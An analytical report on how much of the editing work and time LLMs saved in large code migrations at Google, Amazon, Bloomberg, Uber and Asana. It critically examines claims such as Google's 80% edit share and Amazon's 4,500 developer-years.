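# Share of edits and time saved by LLMs in large enterprise code migrations

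## What a code migration is and what the reported figures count

Nikolov and Taneja (2024) report in *Accelerating code migrations with AI* that a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text and code, wrote 80% of the edits in one large code migration at Google and cut the total time by an estimated 50%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a 2024 post (copied to the programmer Simon Willison's blog) that an AI assistant had saved the company an estimated 4,500 developer-years on upgrades of Java programs.

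A code migration moves existing code to a new version, library, data type or framework without changing what the software does. Examples include moving a program from Java 8 to Java 17 and replacing an old testing library with its successor. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains one kind of migration with an invented toy shop. The shop stores each toy's identification number as a 32-bit integer, which can be no larger than 2,147,483,647. As the numbers near that limit, the shop has to switch to 64-bit integers, and every line of code that reads, stores or computes with a toy's number may have to change.

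Companies put migrations off partly because the benefits of a new system spread thinly across an organisation, so no single team gains enough to do the work unprompted. In *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter of a book on software engineering at Google, Wright calls an order to migrate without extra resources an "unfunded mandate" and describes "haunted graveyards", code so old and obscure that nobody dares to touch it. In *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026) found that the financial data company had a long tail of migrations that were worth doing but never urgent enough to compete with new features. While a migration waits, the old pattern spreads, because engineers copy existing code when they write new code.

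### The stages of a migration

Someone first has to find the places to change. In the toy shop, a text search for `getToyId`, the function that fetches a toy's number, finds many of them, but it also returns lines that need no change and misses places that get the number indirectly, through other variables. Google's developers once migrated a single identifier using similar searches and manual edits, and Ziftci and colleagues put the effort at around two years.

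The next step is to write the edits. These change variables of type `int` to `long` and raise test values above the old limit so that the tests exercise the new format. The developers then build the code (compile it into a program that can run) and run its tests.

The owners of the affected code then review the edits, which are grouped into code changes. A code change is a set of edits reviewed together, and it has landed once reviewers accept it and it becomes part of the company's code. A big migration needs many code changes. Wright describes a Google tool that splits a large edit along project boundaries, tests each piece and mails it to a suitable reviewer. In the last stage, rollout, the new code goes into service, slowly where a mistake would have serious consequences.

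Faster editing does little to speed up a migration that is waiting for review. Bloomberg's engineers used LLMs in two migrations and had opened 2,333 code changes by the end of April 2026. Two months later, 729 of them had been merged, and most of the others had received no decision. Corchero and colleagues concluded that generating the changes had been the easier part, and that the bottleneck was the effort it took the teams that owned the code to review, test and deploy them.

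### What fixed rules can and cannot do

Companies automated migrations long before LLMs, using deterministic tools, which rewrite code by fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. OpenRewrite, an open-source tool that began with Java, turns source code into a tree, applies packaged rules called recipes, and prints the tree back out as code. One recipe shortens `Assert.assertTrue(condition)` to `assertTrue(condition)` throughout a set of test files and updates the import line to match. According to OpenRewrite's *Lossless Semantic Trees (LST)*, the tree preserves the original spacing and adds information that the text lacks, including the type of each field, even one defined in a different project.

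Tools that apply fixed rules work very well on uniform code. Wright's rule of thumb is that an engineer with more than 500 edits to make is better off learning Google's change-generation tools than editing by hand, and Google can land thousands of such changes a day. At Bloomberg, 1,877 of the C++ build tasks already followed a strict company standard, and a fixed generator could convert them without an LLM.

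A rule can't make every edit when the code is varied. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's move from Joda, an older Java library for handling dates and times, to the standard one. A rule can change the old call `Duration.millis()` to `Duration.ofMillis()`. But Joda's `Interval` type has no counterpart in the standard library, so somebody has to rework the logic of the functions that use it, and often the interfaces through which other code calls them.

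In *FreshBrew*, May, Misra and colleagues (2025) tested OpenRewrite, which applies fixed rules, on 228 open-source Java projects that built on Java 8 but not on Java 17. OpenRewrite alone got 54.4% of them to compile and 7.0% to pass all their tests. It could not construct the tree it uses to represent the code in 69 projects, and the pass rate among the other 159 was 10.1%. The sample was hard by design, because May and colleagues started with 6,554 projects that worked on Java 8 and excluded the nearly three-quarters that also built on Java 17 unchanged. They also point out that OpenRewrite is meant to save developers time, with a person finishing the job, so 7.0% is a harsh score for it.

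### Five measures of the same work

Edit share is the fraction of a migration's edits that the LLM wrote, measured in either code changes or characters. Ziftci and colleagues sort code changes into LLM-only, LLM-then-human (a developer edited the LLM's version) and human-only. Their share of code changes combines the first two categories, so it includes every change that the LLM started, even if a developer largely rewrote it.

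Counting changed characters requires edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. For example, changing `int` to `long` in the line `final int toyId = toy.getToyId();` has a distance of 3, because it requires replacing `i` with `l`, inserting `o` and replacing `t` with `g`. Ziftci and colleagues incorrectly print 4 for this edit, which is the count for overwriting all three letters and adding a fourth. They credit the LLM with the distance from the original file to the LLM's version, and developers with the distance from the LLM's version to the one that landed.

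If the LLM makes a needless edit and a developer reverts it, both get credit for the characters they changed, even though the code ends up the same. Character counts are also a poor measure of difficulty. Changing a test value from `1` to `1000000000000L` has an edit distance of 13. Elsewhere in the toy shop's code, a function reads the first bit of a toy's number by shifting it 31 places. With 64-bit numbers, the 31 must become 63. That change has an edit distance of only 2, but the program still compiles if everyone overlooks it.

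The unchanged rate is the share of AI-generated output that landed with no human edits. It excludes work that the LLM never attempted or failed at, so a migration with a high rate can still involve a lot of manual work. Time saved is the time the migration would have taken without the LLM minus the time it took, as a share of the time without the LLM. Developer-years saved is the same difference measured in developer-years. This report counts a developer-year as about 250 working days.

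An invented example puts the measures side by side. A team lands three code changes:

| Code change | Characters, LLM | Characters, developers | Hours by hand | Hours with the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (LLM-only) | 400 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| B (LLM-then-human) | 300 | 100 | 4 | 3 |
| C (human-only) | 0 | 75 | 5 | 5 |

The LLM started two of the three code changes, so its edit share is 67%. Measured by characters, its share is 700 of 875, or 80%. One of its two changes landed without edits, so the unchanged rate is 50%. If the unchanged rate instead counts characters, and the developers' 100 characters of edits in B all replaced the LLM's text, then 600 of its 700 characters remained, or 86%. The time fell from 12 hours to 9, a saving of 25%.

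Those three hours are 0.0015 developer-years at eight hours a day. A company that did the same work a million times would report 1,500 developer-years, and the share of time saved would still be 25%.

### Why edit share is not time saved

Suppose writing edits takes a fraction *f* of a migration's total time, and the LLM cuts that part by a fraction *s*. If nothing else changes, the LLM saves a fraction *f* × *s* of the total time. With *s* = 0.7, a 50% saving requires *f* = 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. Before the LLM, writing edits would have had to take about 71% of the time, leaving 29% for finding the code to change, testing, review and rollout.

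If writing edits took only 40% of the time, the same LLM would save 28% of the total. For the total saving to reach 50%, the other stages would have to take about 37% less time. That is possible because migration systems often also automate finding the places to edit and running the tests, but the LLM may contribute little to that part of the saving. The formula also leaves out the time people spend reading and repairing the LLM's output. If this takes a fraction *r* of the original total, the saving shrinks to *f* × *s* − *r*.

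The edit share also can't simply be substituted for *s*. An LLM that writes 70% of the characters removes 70% of the writing time only if a person would have spent as long per character on the LLM's edits as on the edits left to people. In the invented example, the LLM did not make the hardest change.

Nikolov and colleagues at Google count a migration as a success if AI saves at least half the time for the whole job, including review, rollout and finding the code to change. They report that the speed-up on the edits alone was higher in every case study. When they replaced an old testing library, about 87% of the AI-generated code was merged unchanged, but review speed was the bottleneck, and the team limited how much code it generated each week. Edit share can also understate AI's benefit. Developers told them that even an imperfect first version was valuable because it showed where the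 changes had to go.

### What the time is compared with

Every figure for time saved depends on how long the same migration would have taken without the LLM, whether by hand or with other tools. A company can measure that time, ask people to remember it, or calculate it.

The closest thing to a measurement of time saved comes from Google's work on moving machine-learning models between two programming frameworks. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration from TensorFlow to JAX* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports on two models that experts had migrated by hand in about 16 and 32 hours. Starting from the AI system's output, an expert needed about 2 and 5 hours to reach the same quality, savings of 88% and 84%. These figures cover only two models and only the coding. For small open-source models, the team relied on experts' estimates, which gave a much smaller speed-up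 of 1.7 times, or about 41% less time. The gain was smaller because the manual work was short to begin with and reading the AI's code took a fixed amount of time.

Most companies have no such pairs and rely on memory. The 50% that Ziftci and colleagues report is an estimate by three developers who compared the new system with their earlier manual attempts, and nobody had tracked the hours. Such estimates can be far off. In an early-2025 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average (METR, 2026). That study did not concern large migrations, so the size of the error may not carry over. But *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) also found that perceived results were more positive than objective ones across 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants.

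A calculated counterfactual multiplies the number of items migrated by the estimated time to migrate each one by hand. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer just reached a $260 million dollar milestone* explains that Amazon, AWS's parent company, counted the Java dependencies it had migrated (the outside libraries that programs rely on) and used a typical figure of a day or more of developer time for each. Bloomberg's experts estimated that a manual migration takes about 2 person-days for each C++ project and 1 to 2 for each Python package. With 698 and 31 landed changes respectively, that gives 1,427 to 1,458 person-days, or a little under six developer-years. Corchero and colleagues say that the time per item is expert judgment and that nobody measured it. Bloomberg's total also doesn't subtract the hours that owning teams spent on review or the engineering time that went into the pipelines.

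The choice of what to compare an LLM against matters as much as the arithmetic. For uniform code, the fair comparison is a deterministic tool, and an LLM may save little or no time over one. For low-priority work, the alternative may be no migration at all. Bloomberg's changes would otherwise have stayed in each team's backlog, so those six developer-years are mostly work that nobody was going to do. METR separates speed from value because people with AI take on tasks that now require less effort, and the hours those tasks would once have taken can overstate their value.

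## Google's migrations: most of the edits and about half the time

Google's best-known figures come from its advertising business, which uses dozens of types of numerical identifier for things such as users, merchants and campaigns. Developers had originally defined these as 32-bit integers, and the company expected to run out of numbers. The toy shop example is based on the migration that followed. Nikolov and Taneja first described it in July 2024, Nikolov and colleagues gave more detail in January 2025, and Ziftci and colleagues published a full study that April.

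### How the system migrates an identifier

A developer starts by naming one field, such as the toy's number, in the file that defines the data format. The system looks up that field in Kythe, an index of which pieces of Google's code refer to which others. It collects the direct references, then the references to those, and continues up to five steps from the field. Nikolov and colleagues describe only three rounds. This wide search returns many places that need no change, but the team preferred that to missing places that do. The search can still miss references further away, and the team relied on tests and slow rollouts to catch them.

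Simple programs then sort the locations into four groups. A "not-migrated" location certainly still uses the old format, for instance a test that sets the toy's number to -5. An "irrelevant" location certainly needs no change, for instance a line that only declares a method. A "relevant" location uses the number but fits neither description. The rest are "left-over", and a developer looks at each one and records a decision, which the system applies on its next run. The system runs every night until nothing remains.

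The not-migrated and relevant locations go to the LLM, a version of Gemini that Google trained further on its own code and engineering records. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trains such models on about a trillion tokens (word fragments) of internal material, including broken builds paired with the edits that fixed them.

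For each file, the LLM receives the full text, the lines flagged by the search and a short instruction in English. The Java instruction is to make `toy_id` a `long`, update the references and use numbers above 10 billion in the tests. The LLM may also change other lines. In one toy shop test, the search finds the line that assigns a number to a toy, but the needed edit is a few lines higher, where the test creates that number.

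The system makes three attempts at each file and picks at random among those that succeed. It applies six checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. The LLM returned an answer. A file too long for the LLM fails here.
2. The edit changed more than spaces and line breaks.
3. The new file is still well-formed code, and its structure differs from the original's.
4. The LLM, given the file before and after, answers that the change was necessary.
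5. The code builds.
6. The tests pass.

If a file fails any check, the system discards the LLM's version and leaves the file to a developer. A developer inspects every file that passes, corrects it where needed and sends it to the code's owners in a code change. The study involved 306 reviewers from 149 teams.

### How much the LLM wrote

In twelve months, three developers used the system to migrate 39 identifiers. They landed 595 code changes, with 93,574 characters of edits.

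| Kind of code change | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 25.55% | 152 |
| LLM-then-human | 38.48% | 229 |
| LLM-only | 35.97% | 214 |

The LLM started 443 of the code changes, or 74.45%, which is the published edit share. Its share of characters was 69.46% (64,996 of 93,574). Only 214 of the 443 changes (48%) landed without human edits. The human edits were probably small in many cases, since Nikolov and Taneja found that more than 75% of the characters the LLM changed, in this and other migrations, made it into the codebase.

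Some of the manual work was due to the LLM's mistakes. It sometimes only reformatted a file, added pointless comments or made irrelevant edits, and it was weak in Dart, a programming language that was scarce in its training data. But the sixth check also rejected correct edits when a team's tests were already broken, and the system couldn't run the tools that update the stored outputs some tests compare against. Developers also made some early edits by hand while they were learning to use the system. With fewer broken tests and more practice, the same LLM would have made a larger share of the edits.

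Edits that developers later reverted complicate the LLM's share, because they count toward both the LLM's characters and the developers'. According to Nikolov and colleagues, developers had to revert at least some of the LLM's edits in most cases. Counting these edits can understate or overstate the LLM's share. If 10,000 of its characters were needless and developers simply undid them, leaving those characters out on both sides would raise its share to 54,996 of 73,574, or 75%. If developers instead replaced 10,000 wrong characters with 10,000 right ones, the LLM's useful share would be 54,996 of 83,574, or 66%. Ziftci and colleagues don't say which was more common, but errors of this size would still leave the LLM with roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the characters.

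The overall share mostly reflects a few large identifiers. Three of the 39 account for 63,028 characters, or 67% of the published total. (The counts for individual identifiers add up to 101,906, more than the published total, which would make the share 62%.) The smallest identifier needed 23 characters. Only the two largest needed a slow rollout involving the code owners, and the system did not help with that stage.

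The reports from 2024 and January 2025 put the LLM's share at 80%. Nikolov and colleagues calculated this by comparing the LLM-generated first version of each code change with the version that landed, which seems to leave out code changes that people wrote alone. Leaving those out would also raise Ziftci and colleagues' 69% to 80% if about 12,300 of the 28,578 characters people wrote were in such changes. That is plausible for 152 code changes, but Ziftci and colleagues don't publish the split. The 80% also dates from July 2024 and may cover fewer identifiers.

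Kini and colleagues restate the figure less clearly, describing AI as "fully authoring 80% of the code changes". A reader could easily take this to mean that four in five changes needed no human edits, but in the full study just over one in three needed none.

These shares concern a small amount of text. At 40 words (about 200 characters) a minute, one person could type all 93,574 characters in under eight hours, and the 28,578 credited to people in under two and a half. Edit distance doesn't count false starts, so the developers typed more than that, but typing can't have been most of the work in a year-long project.

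Review alone probably took far longer than the typing. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a Google figure showing that the author of an average code change spends about 60 minutes actively working on it between sending it for review and submitting it. At that rate, 595 code changes would take almost 600 hours. Migration changes may be simpler than average, but even a quarter of that time would be many times what the typing took.

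### Where the 50% comes from

The evidence for the time saved is much weaker than the evidence for the edit share. The 50% is the three developers' own estimate, and nobody tracked their hours. Their feedback had also helped shape the system, and Ziftci and colleagues list this as a possible source of bias.

The developers were comparing the system with earlier migrations in which they had searched the code with regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Such a search misses some places that need changing and returns many that don't. The developers had to check each result, create the code changes, start the tests by hand and wait for them to finish. The new system searched with Kythe, ran the tests overnight and kept an up-to-date list of the changes that were left.

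None of those improvements requires an LLM. A team that wrote the edits by hand but had the same search and test automation would probably also have been faster than the old method. Nobody ran that comparison, and Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge that without a controlled experiment it is difficult to separate the contributions of the system's parts. The 50% is therefore an estimate for the whole system, and the LLM's contribution could be much smaller.

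The search and the LLM share the remaining credit, though. The team chose an imprecise search because a precise one would have been expensive to build and run, and because the LLM could find the right lines once it had the right file. Without the LLM, the team would have needed a more precise search or people to find those lines.

The earlier work is also hard to use as a baseline. One identifier had taken about two years by hand, while the system handled 39 in one year. If all identifiers were alike and calendar time matched effort, the saving would be nearly 99%. The developers' much lower estimate suggests that they allowed for differences in size, or for long waits and careful rollout, but the study doesn't explain how they made the comparison.

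Nikolov and colleagues also mention an expectation that the full manual effort would take hundreds of developer-years. The 50% saving can't be relative to that figure if the 39 identifiers were most of the job. Three developers working for a year is at most three developer-years, so a 50% saving implies about six by the old method, plus reviewers' time. The larger forecast may include many more identifiers, or a developer in every affected team.

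Fifty percent was also the smallest saving that Nikolov and colleagues counted as a success. They published that threshold six months after the estimate appeared, and they don't say when they set it. There is no reason to think that anyone adjusted the estimate to fit, but it deserves a wide margin of error because it is a round number that exactly meets the target and it came from people who had worked on the tool.

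Ziftci and colleagues respond that the edit shares of 74% and 69% are consistent with the developers' estimate. This is weak support because, as the previous section showed, cutting editing by that much halves the total time only if editing takes up about 70% of the job. It might if editing includes reading each file and working out what to change, but nobody measured it. The time estimate also stayed at 50% when the published edit share fell from 80% to 69%, so the two do not seem to be closely linked. Kini and colleagues repeat the 50% in 2026, but they take it from the earlier work, so it is not new evidence.

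The system very likely saved time. Developers had to inspect the 214 LLM-only changes but didn't have to edit them, and they no longer had to start every test run themselves. But the evidence would look much the same whether the true saving was 30% or 60%.

### Google's other migrations

Google's replacement of JUnit 3, an old Java testing library, with JUnit 4 was easier to start because Google already had a list of all the files to change. The prompt listed the steps a person would follow, such as changing the imports, removing an old base class and marking each test with `@Test`. In three months the team migrated 5,359 files and modified more than 149,000 lines. The 87% unchanged rate and the review bottleneck mentioned earlier both come from this migration. Nikolov and colleagues thought fixed rules alone would fail on the many edge cases, but they do not report testing this, and they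 give no figure for the time saved.

The estimated time saving for the move from the Joda time library is about 89%, but only for small clusters. A cluster is a group of files that have to change together because they pass the affected types to one another. The team extrapolated the figure from estimates by technical leads, who compared their experience of the AI system with earlier manual work on a set of code changes. The migration was unfinished, and large clusters, which need careful ordering and coordination with reviewers, were still causing problems.

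The team also used the LLM to remove code left over from finished experiments. The LLM marked the test settings for an old experiment, then deleted them and the code that depended on them. Tests that combined several experiments were the hardest to clean up, and the team left some of them to human reviewers. The team did not report what share of the edits the LLM made or how much time it saved.

Google's move to Arm processors shows that the share of edits attributed to automation can depend heavily on whether code changes or changed lines are counted, even when the tools aren't LLMs. Google wanted software built for x86 processors to run on Arm as well. In *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025) analysed 38,156 code changes from this work. Fixed-rule tools generated 84% of the code changes but only 14% of the changed lines, because most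 of those changes were tiny edits to configuration files.

The Arm team also built an AI agent, an LLM that repeatedly chooses and runs tools, to repair the builds and tests that the fixed rules could not. The team tested the agent by undoing 245 earlier code changes and asking it to fix the resulting failures, and it succeeded in 30% of cases. Christopher and colleagues consider this result a rough indication, since a wrong fix can pass the tests and later code may make a repair easier. They don't estimate the time saved.

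### Six to eight times faster

Google also reports a large speed-up in moving machine-learning models from TensorFlow, an older programming framework, to JAX. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work among three kinds of agent. A planner uses Kythe to trace what a model's code depends on and writes a step-by-step plan. An orchestrator groups the steps into manageable tasks, and a coder carries them out one at a time, building and testing as it goes. The agents also receive written guidance on how the frameworks differ and what the team that owns the model prefers.

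The claim of 6.4 to 8 times faster rests on the two models described in the previous section. The hours for manual migration came from experts who had already migrated the models, but Nikolov and colleagues don't say whether those figures came from records or memory. The comparison is slightly unfair to the system in one respect, because it wrote unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) and the experts did not.

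A bigger concern is that the two models Google timed may not have been typical. Google based part of the agents' guidance on two models that people had already migrated by hand. The paper doesn't specify whether these were the same two models. If they were, the agents had instructions based on the completed migrations.

The team checked quality on six other models from YouTube, running the system more than ten times on each. An LLM judged the results against checklists of what each migrated model should contain. The system satisfied 78% of the items on average, compared with 40% for a single agent without the special guidance. It satisfied only 65% and 59% on the two largest models. Even a full score would not have shown that the code worked correctly. The team did not report how long people needed to finish these six models.

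The hours also cover only coding. Many of the migrated models were not yet in service, so errors could still appear, and Nikolov and colleagues expect debugging to remain a burden. If coding took half the total time, cutting it by 84% would save 42% overall.

Google's public statements are less careful about the baseline. Rogers and Ranganathan (2026) write in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* that work that took several months of an engineer's time can now take a few weeks. The two timed models took about two and four working days by hand, so those measurements can't support a claim about months. In a 2026 keynote reported in Capacity's *Google Cloud declares pilot era over*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said agents had completed a migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Google was already using LLMs for migrations by then, whereas the published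 speed-up is relative to experts working by hand.

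## Amazon's Java upgrades and the 4,500 developer-years

Amazon's best-known figure is much larger than Google's, but the company has published far less about how it calculated the number. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), Jassy told investors on 1 August 2024 that Amazon had used Amazon Q, its AI assistant for software developers, to migrate over 30,000 Java applications in a few months. He said this had saved 4,500 developer-years and $260 million.

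Jassy gave more detail in a LinkedIn post later that month. Upgrading an application to Java 17 had typically taken 50 developer-days and now took a few hours. Amazon had upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months, and developers had shipped 79% of the generated code reviews (Amazon's name for code changes) with no further edits. The $260 million was an estimate of yearly savings.

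Amazon's 79% is the share of automated edits that were left unchanged, including edits made by fixed rules. Google's comparable rate was 48%, but an LLM made all the first edits there, so the gap doesn't show which company had the better LLM.

### How the upgrade tool works

The system first builds the application and runs its tests on the old version of Java. According to AWS's *Dissecting the Performance Gains in Amazon Q Developer agent for code transformation*, deterministic tools then edit the code, and the system builds and tests the result on Java 17. If that fails, an LLM finds the file behind a compilation error and edits it. The system builds again and repeats the process until no errors remain or it reaches its limit on attempts.

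Some of the fixed rules come from OpenRewrite. AWS said so in its preview announcement, *Upgrade your Java applications with Amazon Q Code Transformation (preview)*, and promised to contribute improvements back to the project.

AWS's *Three ways Amazon Q Developer agent for code transformation accelerates Java upgrades* gives examples of edits that rules can make and one that also needed an LLM. A rule can replace `BigDecimal.ROUND_DOWN` with `RoundingMode.DOWN`, or swap the outdated package `javax.security.cert` for `java.security.cert`. But the `X509Certificate` class in the newer package has no `getInstance` method, so code that calls it stops compiling. The LLM rewrote the function to get the certificate from `CertificateFactory` instead.

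AWS has not published what share of the edits at Amazon came from rules rather than the LLM. Haeuptle argues in *Automated Upgrades and Migrations* that rules made more than 80% of them. This is an informed guess based on AWS's description of the tool and his own experience of similar upgrades at the software company SAP.

Even if Haeuptle is right, the LLM may have been essential, because a single error that the rules can't fix is enough to stop an application from building. In Bloomberg's C++ migration, a more extreme case, Corchero and colleagues used an LLM to read each old build file and list its contents in a structured form, then generated the new file from fixed templates. The pipeline depended on the LLM, even though it made none of the edits to those files.

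Researchers at AWS later compared rules and LLMs on the same kind of upgrade. *MigrationBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 300 open-source Java 8 projects, selected to favour large and complicated ones. The basic task required a project to build on Java 17 and pass all its existing tests, without removing any. The harder task also required the latest major version of every library. The LLM agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

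| Method | Basic upgrade | Upgrade with the latest libraries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRewrite alone | 16% | 2% |
| LLM agent | 72% | 15% |
| Agent told to update the libraries | not tested | 46% |
| The same agent with a version lookup tool | not tested | 53% |
| Fixed program updates the libraries, agent repairs the code | not tested | 53% |

The last method matched the best agent with 11% fewer calls to the LLM. When Liu and colleagues checked only that the code compiled, not that it passed tests, the agent's success rate on the basic upgrade rose from 72% to 98%.

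The benchmark makes it likely that an LLM helps with difficult applications, but it can't show how much the LLM contributed in 2024, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out more than a year after Amazon's campaign. Amazon also started with easy cases. At the preview launch, AWS reported that five people had upgraded 1,000 production applications in two days. It later said these were "carefully chosen", had fewer than ten dependencies and needed very few code changes, so fixed rules may have made nearly all of the changes.

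### A day or more for each dependency

AWS calculated the saving of 4,500 developer-years by assuming a day or more of manual work for each dependency, and nobody measured it. At 250 working days a year, the total is 1,125,000 developer-days, or an average of 37.5 days for each of the 30,000 applications. At one day per dependency, the average application would have had 37 or 38 dependencies, which fits AWS's remark that many applications have dozens.

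At the 50 days per application in Jassy's post, 30,000 applications would take 1,500,000 days, or 6,000 developer-years of 250 working days, rather than 4,500. Amazon has not explained the difference. Fifty days may describe a typical application rather than the average, or Amazon may have divided by 365 calendar days, which would give about 4,100 years.

AWS's other estimates are much further from the published total. In its preview announcement, AWS said developers could previously spend "two to three days" upgrading each application. AWS's *Accelerate application upgrades with Amazon Q Developer agent for code transformation* describes a two-day workshop in which 20 developers at a financial services firm upgraded 20 applications. The firm saved 42% of the time, or 24 hours per application, which implies that a manual upgrade takes about 57 hours, or seven working days. AWS doesn't say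 whether the saving takes into account the three weeks the firm spent preparing.

| Basis | Days saved per application | Developer-years for 30,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| "Typical" manual upgrade in Jassy's post | 50 | 6,000 |
| Published total | 37.5 | 4,500 |
| Financial services firm | 3 | 360 |
| Manual upgrade in the preview announcement | 2 to 3 | 240 to 360 |

The first, second and last rows leave out the time spent using the tool. That is reasonable if Jassy's "few hours" is right, because at four hours each, 30,000 applications would take only 60 developer-years. The estimated saving depends almost entirely on how long the manual upgrades would have taken.

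Amazon's applications may have been larger than the firm's, and the job may have grown since the preview. AWS added upgrades to the latest major versions of libraries because customers asked for them, but some of that extra work was optional. The tool could move an application to version 3.2 of Spring Boot, a popular Java framework, even though version 2.7 already runs on Java 17. A developer working by hand might have stopped at 2.7 and never spent some of the days that AWS counts as saved. According to AWS's *How Amazon Q Developer transforms code for Java language upgrades*, the current tool makes only the changes that the new Java version requires, and users can upgrade the remaining libraries in a separate run. AWS hasn't published how many of the dependencies it counted were necessary for Java 17.

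Counting a full day for every dependency also assumes that nobody gets faster. Many applications in a company use the same libraries, so developers could have reused the solution from one upgrade in the next. They could also have run OpenRewrite without an LLM. AWS compares its tool only with manual work, so it credits the AI assistant with the time that OpenRewrite's fixed rules saved.

AWS calls its estimates "conservative" and says the real savings are probably much greater. One day is the bottom of its range, and a difficult library can take longer. But AWS has published no timed manual upgrades to support that range, and its preview announcement suggests a much lower total.

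The way Amazon organised the campaign also contributed to the speed. A central team identified applications the tool was likely to upgrade successfully, estimated the work that would remain on each, and gave the teams that owned them a deadline for the upgrades. It supplied other tools to automate some of the manual steps. An insurance company that tried Amazon Q on four applications estimated that the tool did 36% of the work.

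Amazon has not published the team's estimates of the remaining work, the hours developers spent on review and repairs, or the number of failed upgrades. Bloomberg, by comparison, reported that after at least two months, owners had merged 34.2% of the code changes in its C++ migration and 10.5% of those in its Python migration.

Published research on the tool's users doesn't fill these gaps. In 2024, Omidvar-Tehrani and colleagues studied developers as they reviewed and debugged the tool's Java upgrades. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises their goal as understanding how people and AI work together on such tasks and how developers come to trust the results.

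### The $260 million

The $260 million and the 4,500 developer-years measure different benefits. AWS estimated the dollar figure from the servers it could remove because applications run faster on Java 17. Upgrading by hand or with fixed rules alone would have brought the same savings, so the AI assistant only made them start sooner. If Amazon would otherwise have finished a year later, the tool added roughly one year of savings.

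The $260 million does not appear to be the cost of the developers' time, although Jassy made it sound that way by giving both figures in one sentence on the earnings call. Divided by 4,500, it comes to less than $58,000 per developer-year, which is too little for a software engineer at Amazon. *Amazon GenAI Slashes $260 Million in Costs, Saves 4,500 ‘Years’* (Evans, 2024) called the results "stunning evidence" and later changed developer-years to developer-hours, a unit about 2,000 times smaller.

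### Uber's migration with fixed rules

A company could use AWS's method to calculate a huge saving without using an LLM to rewrite any code. *How Uber Executed A JUnit Migration at Massive Scale* (Mishra and Vejju, 2026) describes how Uber moved more than 75,000 test classes from JUnit 4 to JUnit 5 in four months, changing over 1.25 million lines. Uber first tried generative AI on several files at once, but it failed. The company then used OpenRewrite for the migration and AI only to help debug failed builds and tests.

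The team searched Uber's code for the most common testing patterns and wrote rules for them, adding to the ones OpenRewrite already had. A filter skipped any file with a pattern the rules didn't cover. A script then applied the edits, updated the build settings and ran the tests. The first round produced over 2,000 code changes. The engineers studied the build failures, wrote more rules and ran the system again, eventually producing more than 5,000. They returned files to JUnit 4 when tests failed after the edits.

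If Uber had assumed half a day of manual work per test class, it could have reported saving 37,500 days, or 150 developer-years. Someone who saw only that number couldn't tell whether an LLM or a set of fixed rules had done the work.

In a widely read newsletter article, *We need to talk about migrations with AI*, Gergely wrongly wrote that two engineers "and AI" had completed Uber's migration, and used it as an example of AI making impractical migrations possible. Mishra and Vejju had concluded that fixed rules were more practical than AI for code like Uber's. Google used an LLM for its JUnit migration because its engineers expected fixed rules to fail on the many edge cases. Uber's experience shows that such expectations are worth testing, though the two companies were migrating between different versions of JUnit.

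### Asana's five years and $6 million

Asana, which makes work-management software, used LLMs to rewrite tests when it replaced Enzyme, an old library for testing web interfaces, with React Testing Library. Enzyme tests often inspect the internal parts of a component, while the newer library tests what appears on the page, so many tests need a substantial rewrite. According to Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026), up to four AI agents worked through the code from a five-sentence prompt, and the migration took about a week and a half of engineering time.

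OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026) compares about $12,000 in model and infrastructure costs with a previous staffing plan of about $6 million over at least five years. But Dan Ubilla, who leads Asana's developer productivity group, told Gergely that Asana had classed the migration as low priority and expected it to take five years at that pace, with no team working on it continuously.

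Asana calculated the $6 million with a method much like AWS's. It generously estimated the time needed to migrate one file by hand, multiplied that by the 3,000 or more remaining files, added cleanup time, and multiplied the total by an hourly rate. Asana calls the result "back-of-the-napkin math" and says it also covers improving test coverage and fixing poor tests.

Airbnb's estimate for the same kind of migration was far lower per file. Gergely reports that Airbnb expected to need 1.5 engineering years to migrate 3,500 Enzyme test files by hand, or about 50 minutes each. At Gergely's rate of $300,000 per engineer per year, Asana's $6 million would pay for 20 engineering years, or about 13 hours per file, which is more than 15 times as long. The wider scope of Asana's work may account for some of the difference.

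At Airbnb's time per file, migrating 3,000 files by hand would cost about $390,000. The $12,000 doesn't include the engineers' time, which adds about $9,000 at the same pay. Asana would therefore have spent about $21,000, saving less than $400,000 (95%) against the lower estimate and almost $6 million (more than 99%) against the higher one.

That comparison still leaves out the earlier work of Asana's engineers, who had already migrated about a quarter of the files and improved their testing tools. The company says the agents needed so little instruction because the code was full of good examples to copy. This may help explain why LLMs succeeded at Asana after failing at Uber, though Mishra and Vejju do not say which models they tried or when.

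### The upgrades Amazon completed

The distinction between percentages and totals also applies to Amazon. If an upgrade really took four hours of a developer's time, that is 99% less than 50 days and still 80% less than two and a half days. The tool could have saved most of the effort on the applications it upgraded even if the total was a few hundred developer-years rather than 4,500.

The evidence for the number of upgrades is stronger than the evidence for the time saved. Amazon upgraded tens of thousands of applications and more than half of its production Java systems in under six months. It would have needed 9,000 developers working only on upgrades to do 4,500 developer-years of work in that time. Amazon probably wouldn't have assigned that many, so the realistic alternatives were a slower campaign, more use of fixed rules, or leaving many applications on old versions of Java.

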